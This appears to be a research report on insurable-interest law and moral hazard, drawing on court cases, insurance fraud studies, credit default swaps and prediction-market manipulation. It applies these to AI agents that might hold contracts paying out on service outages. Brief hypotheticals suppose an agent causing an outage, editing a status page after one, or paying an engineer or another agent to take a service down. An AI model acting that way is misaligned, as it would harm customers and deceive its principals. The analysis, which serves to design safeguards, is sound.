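People could get around the rule by having the insured person buy the policy and then transfer it, since everyone has an interest in their own life. The dispute in *Warnock v. Davis*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1881, arose from such an arrangement. In 1872 Henry Grosser, aged 27, applied for a $5,000 policy on his own life. The same day, he agreed to assign nine-tenths of it to the Scioto Trust Association, an Ohio firm that would pay the premiums. He died about eighteen months later. The insurer paid the association, which kept around $4,500 and gave his widow the rest, less what he owed in fees.

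Grosser's estate sued and won. The court said that an insurable interest requires a reasonable expectation of benefit from the person's continued life, based on money, blood or marriage. The association had no such expectation beyond the premiums it had advanced, so it could keep those, with interest, but had to hand over the rest. The court warned that people could otherwise "readily" evade the law by paying someone's premiums in return for the proceeds. It objected that such contracts tend to create a desire for the insured person's death. It found no fraud, and nothing in the opinion suggests that the association harmed Grosser.

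The court relied on an earlier case, *Cammack v. Lewis*, in which a man who owed $70 took out a $3,000 policy at his creditor's suggestion and assigned it to him. The creditor promised the widow a third, so he stood to gain about $2,000 from the death of a man who owed him $70. The creditor in that case too could keep only the debt and what he had spent on the policy.

Thirty years later the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a different kind of transfer in *Grigsby v. Russell* (1911). John Burchard, who needed money for an operation, sold a valid policy on his own life to a Dr. Grigsby for $100 and a promise to pay the future premiums. When Burchard died, his estate argued that Grigsby should get back only his costs. Justice Holmes disagreed and let Grigsby have the full amount.

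Holmes accepted that a policy on a stranger's life gives its holder "a sinister counter-interest in having the life come to an end". But he thought the danger came mainly from letting anyone insure anyone, and was much smaller when the insured person chose a buyer he was "not afraid to trust". He also pointed out that life insurance had become a common form of saving, and that policies would be worth less if their owners could sell only to relatives and creditors. He distinguished Burchard's honest sale from the policy in *Warnock*, which he believed had been taken out to disguise someone else's wager.

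After the sale, Grigsby had the same stake as a gambler, since he gained if Burchard died early and paid another premium for every year that Burchard lived. The decision therefore protects the insured person through consent, not through the holder's incentives. Customers who would suffer from an outage have no comparable protection, because they have no say in who holds an outage contract.

Courts then had to decide which kind of transfer each case involved. In *Finnie v. Walker*, the policies came into force only when the insurer delivered them to the assignees, who paid the first premium. One judge thought the policies were wagers from the start, since Finnie "never had a valid policy to sell", but the court treated the policies as valid and only the assignments as void.

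### Investors and older people's policies

The same question returned on a larger scale in the 2000s with stranger-originated life insurance. In a typical arrangement, an investor or broker persuaded an older person to insure their own life, lent them the premiums and later acquired the policy. Many investors waited until the policy was two years old, because insurers usually find it harder to contest a policy after that. Each step can look like the lawful sale in *Grigsby* even when the whole plan looks like the wager in *Warnock*. The difference depends on what the parties intended when the policy was taken out, which they have good reason not to record.

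Bloink (2010), in *Catalysts for Clarification*, describes the dispute that arose as banks and investment funds bought more policies. Critics in the insurance industry accused the buyers of gambling on deaths. The funds replied that they complied with state law and gave policyholders an alternative to selling back to the insurer, which had long been the only buyer. Insurers also had money at stake, because they profit when people let their policies lapse, and an investor is much less likely to do so.

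An insurer that objected could also lose. The National Law Review's *Sun Life Assurance v. U.S. Bank* describes a case that reached a federal appeals court in 2016. Sun Life had refused to pay a bank that acquired a policy a few years before the insured person died. The trial court ordered Sun Life to pay the benefit, interest, and damages for acting in bad faith. Wisconsin law applied, and the state had changed the traditional remedy, which let an insurer cancel a policy for lack of an insurable interest.

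### The case against the rule

Loshin (2007), in *Insurance Law's Hapless Busybody*, argues that courts should consider abolishing the insurable interest requirement. Loshin says it was originally meant chiefly to stop gambling, and that preventing crime became the main justification only later, in America. The preamble to the 1774 Act on lives supports this view, because it mentions only "a mischievous kind of gaming", and Holmes took the same view of the early English cases. The Act is therefore poor evidence that people were murdering insured strangers. The preamble to the 1745 Act on ships fits Loshin's view less well, since it lists the destruction of ships first, which shows that legislators at least believed people were destroying ships to defraud insurers.

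Loshin's second objection is that an insurable interest is only a rough guide to who is dangerous. The law gives a husband an interest in the life of a wife he hates, but many courts find none in the life of a favourite aunt. A valid interest can even help a murderer avoid suspicion, because a new policy on a relative looks less suspicious than one on a stranger. Holmes claimed only that the rule limited policies to "a roughly selected class" of people who were less likely to kill than criminals in general. Neither gives any figures, and a count of convicted killers wouldn't settle the question, because relatives hold far more policies than strangers do.

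English courts presume affection between spouses, who may insure each other for any amount. A developer can't rely on similar affection in an AI agent that has been assigned a loss.

The third objection is that the insurer usually raises the lack of an insurable interest, and does so only after the loss, to avoid paying. Loshin gives the example of a policy that pays $100, with a 20% chance of a claim, which costs the insurer $20 on average. If there is a 50% chance that a court would declare the policy void, the average cost falls to $10. The insurer then has less reason to turn down a dangerous customer, because it can sell the policy and look for a missing interest after a claim.

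Loshin's numbers are only an illustration, and the record suggests that insurers often did not use the defence. In *Warnock* the insurer had already paid, and in *Grigsby* it gave the money to the court and left the claimants to dispute who should get it. An English judge said in 1884 that the objection had "no real merit" once an insurer had taken the premium. The Law Commission says that insurers now commonly sell businesses policies on important employees for more than the law allows. Whether insurers exploit the rule or ignore it, they aren't screening out dangerous policies before a loss, when screening would help.

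Other remedies give insurers a better reason to avoid risky policies. *Warnock* sent the money to the dead man's estate, and Loshin agrees that this removes the insurer's incentive to sell such policies, although he thinks it is unfair to innocent holders. Courts can also make a careless insurer pay for the harm. *Negligence*, a law-review note, discusses *Liberty National v. Weldon*, an Alabama case about a woman who insured her young niece without an insurable interest and then poisoned her. The court held three insurers liable for issuing the policies.

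Loshin would leave the problem to insurers, who already use deductibles, coverage limits and exclusions for early suicide to keep claims down. The argument is reasonable where the insurer pays for every loss. It is weaker for a prediction market, where losing traders pay the winners and the exchange typically earns a fee on each trade, so the exchange loses nothing directly when a trader causes an outage.

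### Reform in England and abolition in Australia

England has spent nearly two decades reviewing the rule without replacing it. The Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart began work on insurance law in 2006 and published papers on insurable interest in 2008, 2011 and 2015, and draft bills in 2016 and 2018. They wanted to keep the requirement but drop the criminal offence, and to allow useful policies that the present law prevents, such as insurance on children and unmarried partners. The 2018 bill covered only life and similar insurance, because respondents saw little need to change the law for other kinds. The Scottish Law Commission's *Insurance law* page attributes the delay since then to competing priorities.

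The insurance industry overwhelmingly wants to keep the rule, according to Routledge's description of a recent book that defends it. Insurers may find the rule useful against fraud, but Loshin would also expect them to support it because they benefit from a way to avoid paying claims.

Parliament may have removed part of the insurable interest requirement by accident. Outside marine and life insurance, the requirement in England rested largely on an 1845 law that made wagers unenforceable. The Gambling Act 2005 repealed that provision, and nobody in Parliament discussed how the repeal would affect insurance. Lawyers still disagree about whether the requirement survived, but the Lloyd's Market Association told the Law Commission that the change had no practical effect. One likely reason is that ordinary property insurance pays only for a proven loss, which is enough to prevent a stranger from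 collecting on a burned house. Life policies and event contracts pay a fixed sum whether or not the holder has lost anything, so they need a separate rule requiring the holder to have a stake.

Australia deliberately went further, relaxing the insurable interest requirement for general insurance in 1984 and abolishing it for life insurance in 1995. Atmeh (2011), in *Regulation Not Prohibition*, argues from international comparisons that other countries should give up the doctrine too. Australia's life insurance market has continued to operate, which suggests that insurers can manage without the rule. Testing whether the rule saved lives would require comparing the number of killings for insurance money before and after 1995, adjusted for the number of policies on other people's lives. Such killings are so rare that even a real increase could be hard to detect.

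Even a finding of no increase would apply only partly to AI agents. An Australian who kills for an insurance payout still faces prison and generally cannot collect the money, and insurers still ask why a customer wants the policy. A developer who dropped the rule for an agent would need substitutes for all three safeguards.

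## Statistical studies: does being paid for a loss make the loss more likely?

The old court cases show that some people wrecked ships or killed for a payout, but nobody counted the policies that ended without a loss. Modern insurers keep records of policies with and without losses, so economists can compare how often losses happen under more and less generous payouts.

The main difficulty is that people choose their own insurance. If drivers with generous theft insurance lose more cars, the insurance may have made them careless or dishonest (moral hazard), or drivers who already parked on dangerous streets may have bought more of it (adverse selection). Dionne (2012), in *The Empirical Measure of Information Problems with Emphasis on Insurance Fraud*, treats the distinction as a question of causality, because the contract changes the risk under moral hazard, whereas existing risk affects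 the choice of contract under adverse selection. One way to separate them is to find a change in the payout that policyholders didn't choose and see whether losses change afterward.

Trading agents would raise the same difficulty. If services fail more often when an agent holds contracts that pay out on their failure, the agent may be causing the outages, or it may just be good at predicting them, which is what a prediction market is supposed to reward.

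### Car theft in Quebec

Ordinary car insurance pays what the car was worth just before the theft. *Replacement cost and replacement insurance*, from Quebec's financial regulator, the AMF, gives the example of a $30,000 truck that is worth $10,000 a few years later. The insurer pays at most $10,000 for it. In the late 1980s Canadian insurers introduced a replacement cost endorsement, an add-on, usually covering the first two years, that gives the owner a new vehicle after a total theft. Because the car keeps losing value while the payout stays the same, an owner gains most from a theft just before the add-on expires.

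*Assurance valeur à neuf et vols d'automobiles* (Bujold, Dionne and Gagné, 1997) looked for this pattern in 130,851 policies that twelve Quebec insurers issued in 1992. Owners made 408 claims for the theft of a whole car. Once the study allowed for location, claims history and other characteristics, the add-on seemed to make no difference overall to the chance of a theft claim. But for 1990 models, whose add-on was about to run out, that chance was 0.648%, against an average of 0.235% for other cars. Thieves don't know what insurance an owner has, so ordinary theft shouldn't depend on it.

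That is nearly a threefold increase, but it comes from only 831 cars. A rate of 0.648% means about five thefts, compared with two at the ordinary rate. The result is statistically significant at the 5% level, though one or two more or fewer thefts would change the estimate a lot. Bujold and colleagues also couldn't tell fraud from carelessness. The two can overlap, as when an owner leaves the keys in an unlocked car and hopes somebody takes it.

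Dionne and Gagné (2000), in *Replacement Cost Endorsement and Opportunistic Fraud in Automobile Insurance*, separated the explanations by looking at thefts of parts as well. An owner gets a new car only if the whole car disappears, so there is little to gain from faking the theft of a part. Each explanation therefore predicts a different pattern among drivers with the add-on:

| Explanation | Thefts of parts | Thefts of whole cars |
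|---|---|---|
| Riskier drivers chose the add-on | More throughout | More throughout |
| Drivers took fewer precautions | More, especially near the end | More, especially near the end |
| Drivers faked thefts | No change | More, but only near the end |

The claims matched the last row. The comparison assumes that the same precautions protect both the car and its parts. That is reasonable for a locked garage, but an owner who leaves the keys in the ignition mainly risks losing the whole car. Some carelessness could therefore look like fraud in these data.

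### False reports in Taiwan and Quebec

A driver in Taiwan who has theft insurance but no flood insurance can be paid for a car ruined by a typhoon only by claiming that it was stolen. In *Typhoons and Opportunistic Fraud*, Pao, Tzeng and Wang (2014) studied ten typhoons between 2004 and 2008, using the records of an insurer with over a fifth of the market. Owners without flood insurance made 63% of the claims for whole-car theft in the month before a typhoon and 80% in the month after.

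The overall rate of these claims rose from 0.053% to 0.064% of policies. Together, the figures imply that claims from owners without flood cover rose by about half, or roughly 18 extra claims per 100,000 policies, while claims from owners with flood cover fell by about a third. Thieves would have no reason to avoid cars with flood cover, even though they might well steal more after a flood, when garages need spare parts. Thefts of parts didn't show the pattern, and it appeared mainly in the regions that the typhoons hit. Any differences the insurer can't see between people who buy flood cover and those who don't would have shown up before the typhoons too.

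The typhoon had already wrecked these owners' cars, and the owners changed only how the insurer recorded the loss. An AI agent would be doing something similar if it edited the status page after an outage.

Another study that Dionne describes is more troubling for the insurable-interest rule. A deductible is the part of each loss that the driver must pay, so a larger one gives the driver more reason to avoid accidents. When there were no outside witnesses to an accident, Quebec drivers with a $500 deductible reported losses 25% to 32% higher than those with a $250 deductible. On an average claim of about $2,550, that added $628 to $812, far more than the extra $250 they had to pay. When witnesses were likely, the deductible had no significant effect. This fits the earlier prediction that making an agent bear a loss also rewards it for falsifying the record, and it suggests that independent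 witnesses help prevent this.

### Buildings insured for more than they were worth

In 1968 the US Congress authorised state schemes known as FAIR plans, which sold property insurance in city neighbourhoods that private insurers had abandoned. Many plans paid the cost of rebuilding minus depreciation, without adjusting for the neighbourhood's decline. *The Bronx Is Burning* (Ellen, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1973 newspaper investigation that found Chicago landlords insuring buildings for 20 to 30 times what they had paid for them.

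A fire costs such a landlord only the rent the building would still have earned, minus expenses. If that net rent is worth $10,000 today and the policy pays $30,000, the landlord has the same incentives as the house owner with 200% cover.

Ellen and colleagues had no records showing which buildings had FAIR policies, so they used old directories from 26 cities to find neighbourhoods that insurers' offices had left between 1940 and 1967, where owners were most likely to need a FAIR plan. Because such neighbourhoods were often in decline anyway, the researchers measured how much worse these areas did after 1968 than other parts of the same city, and compared that gap between states that had FAIR plans by 1970 and states that didn't.

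In the FAIR states, the neighbourhoods that insurers had left lost an additional 313 pre-war homes per census tract, about 30% of the average stock in 1950. The losses were concentrated in rental and multi-family buildings. Owner-occupied homes showed little effect, which would fit if owners who live in their buildings have more to lose. When the researchers repeated the test with law firms' offices instead of insurers', they found no effect, so the result doesn't simply reflect businesses moving out.

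Homes can be lost to decay as well as fire, so Ellen and colleagues looked at fires directly. They compared 43 large cities over 16 separate years and found 32% more building fires after 1968 in the FAIR states. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 4% to 68% based on its standard error. It also averages over all buildings, including those without a FAIR policy, so the effect on buildings that had one was presumably larger.

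The fire figures include accidents, and a government review in 1978 found no conclusive evidence that the plans encouraged arson. Weak screening was a problem as well as the size of the payouts. Illinois's plan turned down just 1% of applicants, and insurers shared the losses across the whole state, so no single company had much reason to be careful. Reforms in 1980 reduced over-insurance and allowed stricter checks. The estimated effect on fires then fell by about half, but the estimate is too uncertain to show which reform helped or whether the effect had disappeared.

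More recent American data contradict what moral hazard predicts. Some states make insurers pay a policy's full face value after a total loss, even if the house was worth less. Across more than four million home-insurance claims from 2002 to 2011, fire losses were less common in those states. One explanation is that homeowners respond to what they believe affects the payout, such as house prices, and overlook the laws that determine it. An AI agent that can read its full contract would be less likely to overlook the terms that determine its payout.

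### Life insurance and suicide

Life insurers usually refuse to pay for a suicide in the first year or two of a policy. If the payout influences some of these deaths, suicides should become more common once that period ends. *A study on the effect of exclusion period on the suicidal risk* (Yip and Chen, 2014) examined claims at a Hong Kong insurer with a 12-month exclusion. Between 1997 and 2011 the insurer received claims for 1,243 deaths, 106 of them suicides. The risk of suicide was higher after the exclusion ended. The average payout for a suicide was about HK$666,000, compared with HK$498,000 for other deaths. Australian insurers' data show a similar rise in suicides in the two years after a 13-month exclusion.

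This doesn't establish that insurance caused any of the deaths. People already at risk may be more likely to buy a policy, or a larger one. In Hong Kong, suicide claims peaked on day 1,039 of the policy, almost two years after the exclusion had ended, so people don't seem to have been waiting for that date. Families also have less reason to file a claim that the insurer will refuse, so the records may miss some early deaths and make the later rise look larger than it was. And since the money goes to someone else, these deaths are weak evidence of how people respond to a payout they would receive themselves.

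### Credit default swaps and empty creditors

Credit default swaps are the closest modern equivalent of the old wagering policies. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if a named company or government defaults on its debt. The buyer generally doesn't need to have lent the borrower anything.

A buyer who hasn't lent to the company usually can't do much to cause a default, but a lender often can, because a company in trouble may need its lenders' consent to reduce its debts and avoid bankruptcy. The law professors Henry Hu and Bernard Black used the term "empty creditor" for a lender that has insured its loan but kept its right to vote on such changes.

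Suppose a company owes a lender $100 million and offers to repay $80 million. In bankruptcy the lender would recover only $50 million, so it accepts if it has no swap. Now suppose it has a swap that covers its whole loss, but only if the company goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy would then bring the lender $50 million from the company and $50 million from the swap, so it rejects the offer.

The swap leaves the lender better off in bankruptcy than under the offer, even though the payout is no more than the lender lost on its loan and so seems to respect the indemnity limit. The lender would not have recovered the full $100 million even under the offer. Bankruptcy costs it $30 million compared with the offer, and the swap pays $50 million. A swap on more than $60 million of the debt would be enough to change its vote.

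Bolton and Oehmke (2010) modeled this formally in *Credit Default Swaps and the Empty Creditor Problem* and found that swaps also have a benefit. A lender with swaps can more easily refuse a bad offer, so companies are less likely to default just to get better terms, and they can borrow more. But lenders in the model buy more cover than is best overall, which leads to too many costly bankruptcies.

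Subrahmanyam, Tang and Wang (2014), in *Does the Tail Wag the Dog?*, tested whether companies get into more trouble once traders can buy swaps on them. An earlier version of the paper describes a sample of 901 North American companies on which swaps began trading between 1997 and 2009. Credit-rating downgrades and bankruptcies both increased significantly after trading began. The increase remained after statistical controls for the possibility that traders want swaps on companies already heading for trouble. It was stronger where more of the swaps excluded restructuring, meaning they paid nothing if lenders agreed to reduce the debt. Lenders with such swaps have the most to gain from refusing a deal, so the result supports the empty-creditor explanation, although controls of this kind can never account for everything traders knew.

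*Identifying Empty Creditors with a Shock and Microdata* examines the mechanism more directly, using records of individual banks' loans and swaps. When a change in German insolvency law removed empty creditors' influence, the estimated probability of default fell for companies with swaps on their debt, and fell further where lenders had insured more of their loans.

By contrast, *Distressed Debt Restructuring in the Presence of Credit Default Swaps* found no sign that insured lenders made bankruptcy more likely among American companies that restructured their debts or went bankrupt between January 2007 and June 2011. It did find that lenders recovered more from restructurings where empty creditors were more likely to be present, which is consistent with Bolton and Oehmke's bargaining argument. *Credit default swaps around the world* reports little consensus about the net effect of these swaps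 on companies.

### An arranged default

In 2018 a swap holder tried to pay a company to default. GSO Capital Partners, part of Blackstone, had bought credit default swaps on the home builder Hovnanian and offered it cheap loans if it would skip an interest payment on bonds held by its own subsidiary. Hovnanian had the money to make the payment and would pay every other bondholder on time. *Unconventional CDS Credit Events*, an article by the law firm Kramer Levin, explains that the loans were a way for GSO to share its gains from the swaps with Hovnanian. It adds that a standard swap pays out after a missed payment of just $1 million.

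The plan also included new long-term bonds with a low interest rate. Such bonds trade well below their face value, and a swap pays the difference, so the new bonds would have increased the payout.

Solus Alternative Asset Management, an investment fund that had sold swaps on Hovnanian, sued in January 2018 to stop the deal, which its *Complaint* called "an imminent fraud". The judge refused to block it. In April, officials at the US derivatives regulator warned that the swap market depends on companies trying to avoid default (CFTC, 2018). The regulator's chairman said that manufactured defaults might count as market manipulation (K&L Gates, *By Indirections Find Directions Out*, 2018). GSO and Solus settled on May 30 (The Real Deal, *Blackstone, Solus settle Hovnanian credit default swap dispute*, 2018). Hovnanian made the overdue payment, so the default did not trigger the swaps.

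GSO could pay the people who controlled Hovnanian's accounts instead of controlling them itself. The default would have cost Hovnanian almost nothing, so even a modest share of the swap gains was worth accepting. Similarly, an agent without server access could pay an engineer or another agent to take a service down.

Solus also told the court that GSO owned a substantial amount of Hovnanian's debt and shares. GSO would therefore have satisfied a rule that only required the buyer to have lent to the company. This particular default wouldn't have hurt the other bondholders, so to catch the scheme, a regulator would have had to work out GSO's net exposure to it.

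### Europe's ban on uncovered swaps

Since November 1, 2012, the European Union has had an insurable-interest rule that requires buyers of swaps on its governments' debt to hold a risk that the swap offsets. During the debt crisis, politicians had accused speculators of using swaps to push up borrowing costs in Greece and elsewhere (Howell 2016).

The simplest valid interest is holding the government's own bonds. The Regulation also accepts assets or debts whose value moves with those bonds, and under its detailed rules a correlation of 70% over the previous year is enough. The swap must be in proportion to the risk, which works as a loose indemnity limit. Market-makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell, are exempt. *EU short-selling ban hits liquidity, hikes uncertainty* reports that on the first morning these dealers were still unsure what the rules allowed.

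Trading shrank before the ban began. GlobalCapital's *Liquidity In E.U. Sovereign CDS Plunge Ahead Of Ban* reported that the net amount of swaps outstanding was roughly 112 billion, the lowest on record. A year later, *Adverse Liquidity Effects of the EU Uncovered Sovereign CDS Ban* (2014), by the derivatives industry's trade body, ISDA, found sharp falls in the number and volume of trades.

ISDA's members earn money from this trading, but academic studies also found drawbacks to the ban. *The EU ban on uncovered sovereign credit default swaps* found that the bid–ask spread, the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell, widened for swaps that the ban covered and narrowed for swaps on other countries. Powell's (2017) digest of the study, published under the same title, adds that prices became less volatile but took longer to adjust. Meyfredi and O'Kane, in *An Examination of the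 Impact of the EU Ban on Naked Purchases*, found that after the ban swap prices were less useful for predicting bond prices, and that bond prices moved first in most core EU countries. These findings give some support to the earlier worry that an insurable-interest rule would make market prices slower to reflect bad news.

The benefits are harder to measure. GlobalCapital's *ESMA Sees Spreads Tighten Post-Naked Sov CDS Ban* reports that the EU's markets regulator found governments' credit spreads had narrowed by about 0.26 percentage points since March 2012. But the European Central Bank announced a plan to buy government bonds that year, which probably mattered more. A study summarised in Finadium's *ECB paper* (2019) used intraday prices and found that the ban did more than other measures to stop volatility spreading from one government's swaps to another's.

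Traders had legal ways around the ban because it covers only swaps on governments. Someone who expected Italy to do badly could buy swaps on Italian banks, or borrow Italian bonds and sell them. The shift towards bond prices is consistent with some traders doing this, though it could also reflect a smaller swap market. A firm could also exploit the correlation test by looking for an asset that happens to qualify and using it to justify the swap it wanted. Correlations also change. ISDA found that after the ban, swaps became less closely correlated with the other assets that firms had used them to protect.

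These studies can't show whether the rule prevents sabotage, because very few swap buyers could make a government default. The rule also does nothing about empty creditors, who are allowed to buy the swaps because they own the bonds.

### The size of the effect and the limit on stakes

The best estimates for insured property suggest that being paid for a loss can greatly increase its likelihood relative to the usual risk, but that the increase is small in absolute terms. In Quebec, theft claims nearly tripled near the end of replacement cover, which amounted to about four extra claims per thousand cars. More than 99% of the owners who could have profited made no claim. The evidence on default swaps is too mixed to support an estimate.

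AI agents might respond quite differently from people. The Quebec figure is low because most people won't fake a theft, whatever the payout. A thousand copies of one model have the same training, so in similar circumstances they might all leave the service alone or all take it down. The insurance studies are good evidence that the incentive changes what some people do, but a developer can't use them to estimate what share of agents would act on it.

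The studies support a limit on stakes. Fraud in Quebec appeared only when the replacement car was worth much more than the old one, and FAIR plans did the most damage where payouts exceeded a building's value to its landlord. Keeping the payout N no higher than the loss L would remove the profit from a loss. None of the studies tracks how behaviour changes as N moves from slightly below L to slightly above it, so they provide no evidence that 100% of the loss is a natural threshold.

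Carelessness begins at stakes well below L. Ellen and colleagues cite an estimate by Weisburd that each additional $100 of car insurance cover in Israel led to 1.7% more accidents. If an agent's job includes preventing outages, its stake should therefore be well under L, so that it still gains from doing the job properly.

L is also easy to overstate. The lender with an $80 million offer had less to lose than the $100 million it was owed. Similarly, if an agent would have forfeited part of its pay anyway for missing other targets, it loses less from an outage than the principal deducts.

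## Cases and trading data: prediction markets where traders could decide the outcome

Traders on a prediction market usually own nothing that the event would damage, whereas most people in the insurance studies owned the car or building they had insured. Some traders can also decide the outcome. Macey and Enriques call a contract "corruption-prone" if any participant can materially influence the event it pays on, through their own conduct or that of people they influence. The definition depends only on the contract, so a regulator can apply it without proving that any trader meant to cheat.

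### Which contracts Macey and Enriques would keep off the market

They separate manipulation by trading, by lying and by acting. Manipulation by trading means buying contracts to make an event look likely, and they would mostly leave it alone because the manipulator tends to lose money. Spreading false news to move a price is fraud, which existing law covers. Manipulation by acting means changing the event or the way it is settled. They argue that only this justifies keeping a contract off the market. They model this on insurance law, including the 1774 Act, which voided wagers on people's lives whether or not anyone had committed murder to win them.

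They would have exchanges and regulators presume against listing contracts on:

- acts that people perform themselves, such as attending an event
- discretionary decisions by referees
- statements or decisions that one person controls
- outcomes whose official source is compromised
- events that would do grave harm and that are hardly worth forecasting

An exchange could rebut the presumption by showing that safeguards remove the influence. These could include objective settlement criteria, independent checks, position limits, and a ban on trading by people who can affect the result. The exchange could also show that the stakes are too low to matter, or that the contract is useful enough for hedging (buying protection against a loss). Macey and Enriques would allow contracts on the Federal Reserve's interest rates because they are useful for hedging, even though only twelve people set those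 rates. They also worry less about events that are easy to rig but easy to monitor, such as the result of a reality show.

Macey and Enriques's hedging exception applies to the contract, whoever buys it. Once an exchange lists interest-rate contracts, people with no loan or savings can buy them too. Suppose a shop loses sales whenever its payment service fails. If the law tested each holder's insurable interest, the shop could buy outage contracts up to the size of its loss, but an agent with administrator access to the service and no loss of its own could not. Under a listing ban, neither could buy them. The ban is much easier to enforce because nobody has to find out what each trader stands to lose. Macey and Enriques think businesses would lose little from the ban, since they hardly use prediction markets for hedging and have better instruments for most risks.

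### People who controlled the event

In February 2026 George Santos, a former congressman with a fraud conviction, traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026), the law firm Akin Gump's account of the regulator's findings, describes his trades and posts. He began buying Yes contracts on Kalshi on February 12. On February 22 he asked on X which suit he should wear to the speech, the price rose sharply within hours, and he sold all his contracts. The next day he suggested that the weather might force a cancellation, and the price fell. Hours later he posted a video insisting that he would attend, which pushed the price up again. About 40 minutes later he began buying No contracts. On the day of the address he posted about watching it on an airport television and sold his No contracts at a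 profit.

The regulator announced a settlement on July 31 that required Santos to give up about $17,500 in profits, pay a $17,500 penalty and stay off registered exchanges for three years. He neither admitted nor denied the findings, according to The Block's *Former Rep. George Santos agrees to pay $35,000 in CFTC settlement*. Kalshi separately fined him $71,356 and banned him for life, as NPR's *Kalshi bans former congressman George Santos for life* reports.

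Santos sold both positions before the contract settled, so he made his money from changes in the price, not the outcome. But his posts moved the price because he would decide whether to go. The same claims from a stranger would have been less convincing, and Santos could have contradicted them. His case combines lying with control of the event, so Macey and Enriques's categories can overlap.

The U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York (2025) charged two Cleveland Guardians pitchers, Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, with rigging individual pitches for gamblers who bet on them. A sports bet on whether the next pitch will miss the strike zone works much like an event contract. Prosecutors alleged that the pitchers took several thousand dollars and helped two gamblers win at least $460,000, according to the Brooklyn Eagle. In February 2026 they added at least five more games to the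 allegations and described newly retrieved messages in which Clase used code words like "rooster", according to Bloomberg Law's *MLB Pitcher Used ‘Rooster’ Texts to Tip Off Bettors, US Says* (2026).

On December 7, 2026, a jury convicted Clase on all four counts, including wire fraud conspiracy and conspiracy to influence sporting contests by bribery (Inquisitr, *Brooklyn jury finds Guardians' Emmanuel Clase guilty on all 4 conspiracy counts*, 2026). It convicted Ortiz only of conspiring to launder money and acquitted him of the other three charges (Associated Press, *Guardians pitchers Clase, Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy*, 2026).

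Macey and Enriques use this case to argue that punishment after the event isn't enough. Pitchers often miss the strike zone, so one deliberate miss looks normal. As with the home builder Hovnanian, a small share of the profit was allegedly enough to secure cooperation. A rule that only barred athletes from betting would not have covered the gamblers.

Someone can also decide a bet without having any money in it. On October 30, 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket had staked about $84,000 on which words would be said on the call, and Armstrong settled the contracts in a few seconds. He said he did it spontaneously after a colleague shared a link. He apparently did it for fun, and there is no sign that he had bet.

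It can be hard to tell whether a trader in these markets knew an outcome or decided it. The regulator ordered a former White House teleprompter operator named Perez to pay $172,000 over Kalshi trades on which words a speaker would say (The Block's *Former White House teleprompter operator ordered to pay $172,000 for Kalshi trades* (2026)). A teleprompter operator normally sees the speech beforehand and could perhaps also add a word to it.

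The most violent case involved ordinary financial options. On April 11, 2017, three bombs exploded beside the team bus of Borussia Dortmund, a publicly traded German football club, injuring the defender Marc Bartra and a police officer. Prosecutors said the bomber, Sergei W., had bought 15,000 put options, which gain value when a share price falls, and hoped to profit from the attack. In November 2018 a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison for attempted murder. Like the murder of Joseph Raber, the case shows that a payout can lead to violence, but not how often.

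### The market that never opened

The fear of paying for violence had already ended the Policy Analysis Market in 2003. The project, funded by the US Defense Department's research agency DARPA, would have let people trade on events in the Middle East, including coups and assassinations. As Macey and Enriques recount, the government cancelled it within days of the press exposing it that July. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned of moral hazard. A terrorist could buy contracts on an attack and then carry it out, or trade to mislead the officials watching the prices.

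Macey and Enriques agree that nobody should list a contract on a biological attack on Israel, one of the examples shown to Congress, but they see no problem with a contract on regime change in Iran. A more recent case makes that distinction look doubtful. In April 2026 prosecutors charged an American soldier who had helped plan the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. He allegedly bet about $33,000 on the raid and cashed out roughly $400,000 (Roytburg, 2026, *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading*). The charges concern classified information, and nobody has alleged that he changed the operation to win his bet. But people who plan such raids may have some say in whether and when they happen, so contracts on a change of government can also reward the people who bring it about.

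The 2003 market never traded, so its cancellation is evidence of what politicians feared, not of what traders would have done.

### Bitcoin contracts that settled every five minutes

These cases came to light one at a time, but *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examines every trade in a whole series of contracts. Polymarket's five-minute contract pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin at the end of the period is at or above its price at the start, and nothing otherwise. A new one opens every five minutes, day and night. Until August 2026, each contract settled on a single closing price, which an outside service called Chainlink calculated from many exchanges. A trader who held contracts could therefore buy or sell Bitcoin in the last few seconds to try to push its price past the starting price.

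The researchers looked for these pushes on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. They compared 100 days before Polymarket had any such contracts with the 56 days after it launched the five-minute version on February 12, 2026. In the later period, about 243,000 accounts ("wallets") traded across 16,073 rounds. Binance's price is an imperfect stand-in for the official price, and its closing price agreed with the official result about 85% of the time.

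After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of a round, relative to the rest of the round, rose by 50%. The increase was concentrated in the roughly 6% of rounds where the contract was still close to even odds, so a small push could change the result. In those rounds the final jump was about 3.9 times as large as in the others. Within ten seconds, about a quarter of the price movement had reversed in the near-even rounds, and a tenth in the others. If traders had been reacting to news, the price should have stayed at its new level.

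Dai and colleagues then labelled a round as manipulated if its final burst of trading was among the largest 10%, measured against normal trading in the same round. About half of these bursts went against the side that the market favoured. The underdog then won far more often than usual:

| Market's estimate of the underdog's chance | Underdog's wins in normal rounds | Underdog's wins after a push in its favour |
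|---|---|---|
| 40–50% | 41% | 65% |
| 30–40% | 29% | 68% |
| 20–30% | 18% | 54% |
| 10–20% | 9% | 54% |
| Up to 10% | 1% | 34% |

Pushing the price of Bitcoin can be profitable on average even if it sometimes fails. Suppose a trader holds 5,000 contracts that each pay $1 if an outcome with a 10% chance occurs. If buying enough Bitcoin to raise that chance to 40% costs $500 in fees and bad prices, it adds 0.3 × $5,000 = $1,500 to the expected payout, for an expected gain of $1,000. About 105,000 contracts changed hands in a typical round, so a position of that size would be easy to overlook.

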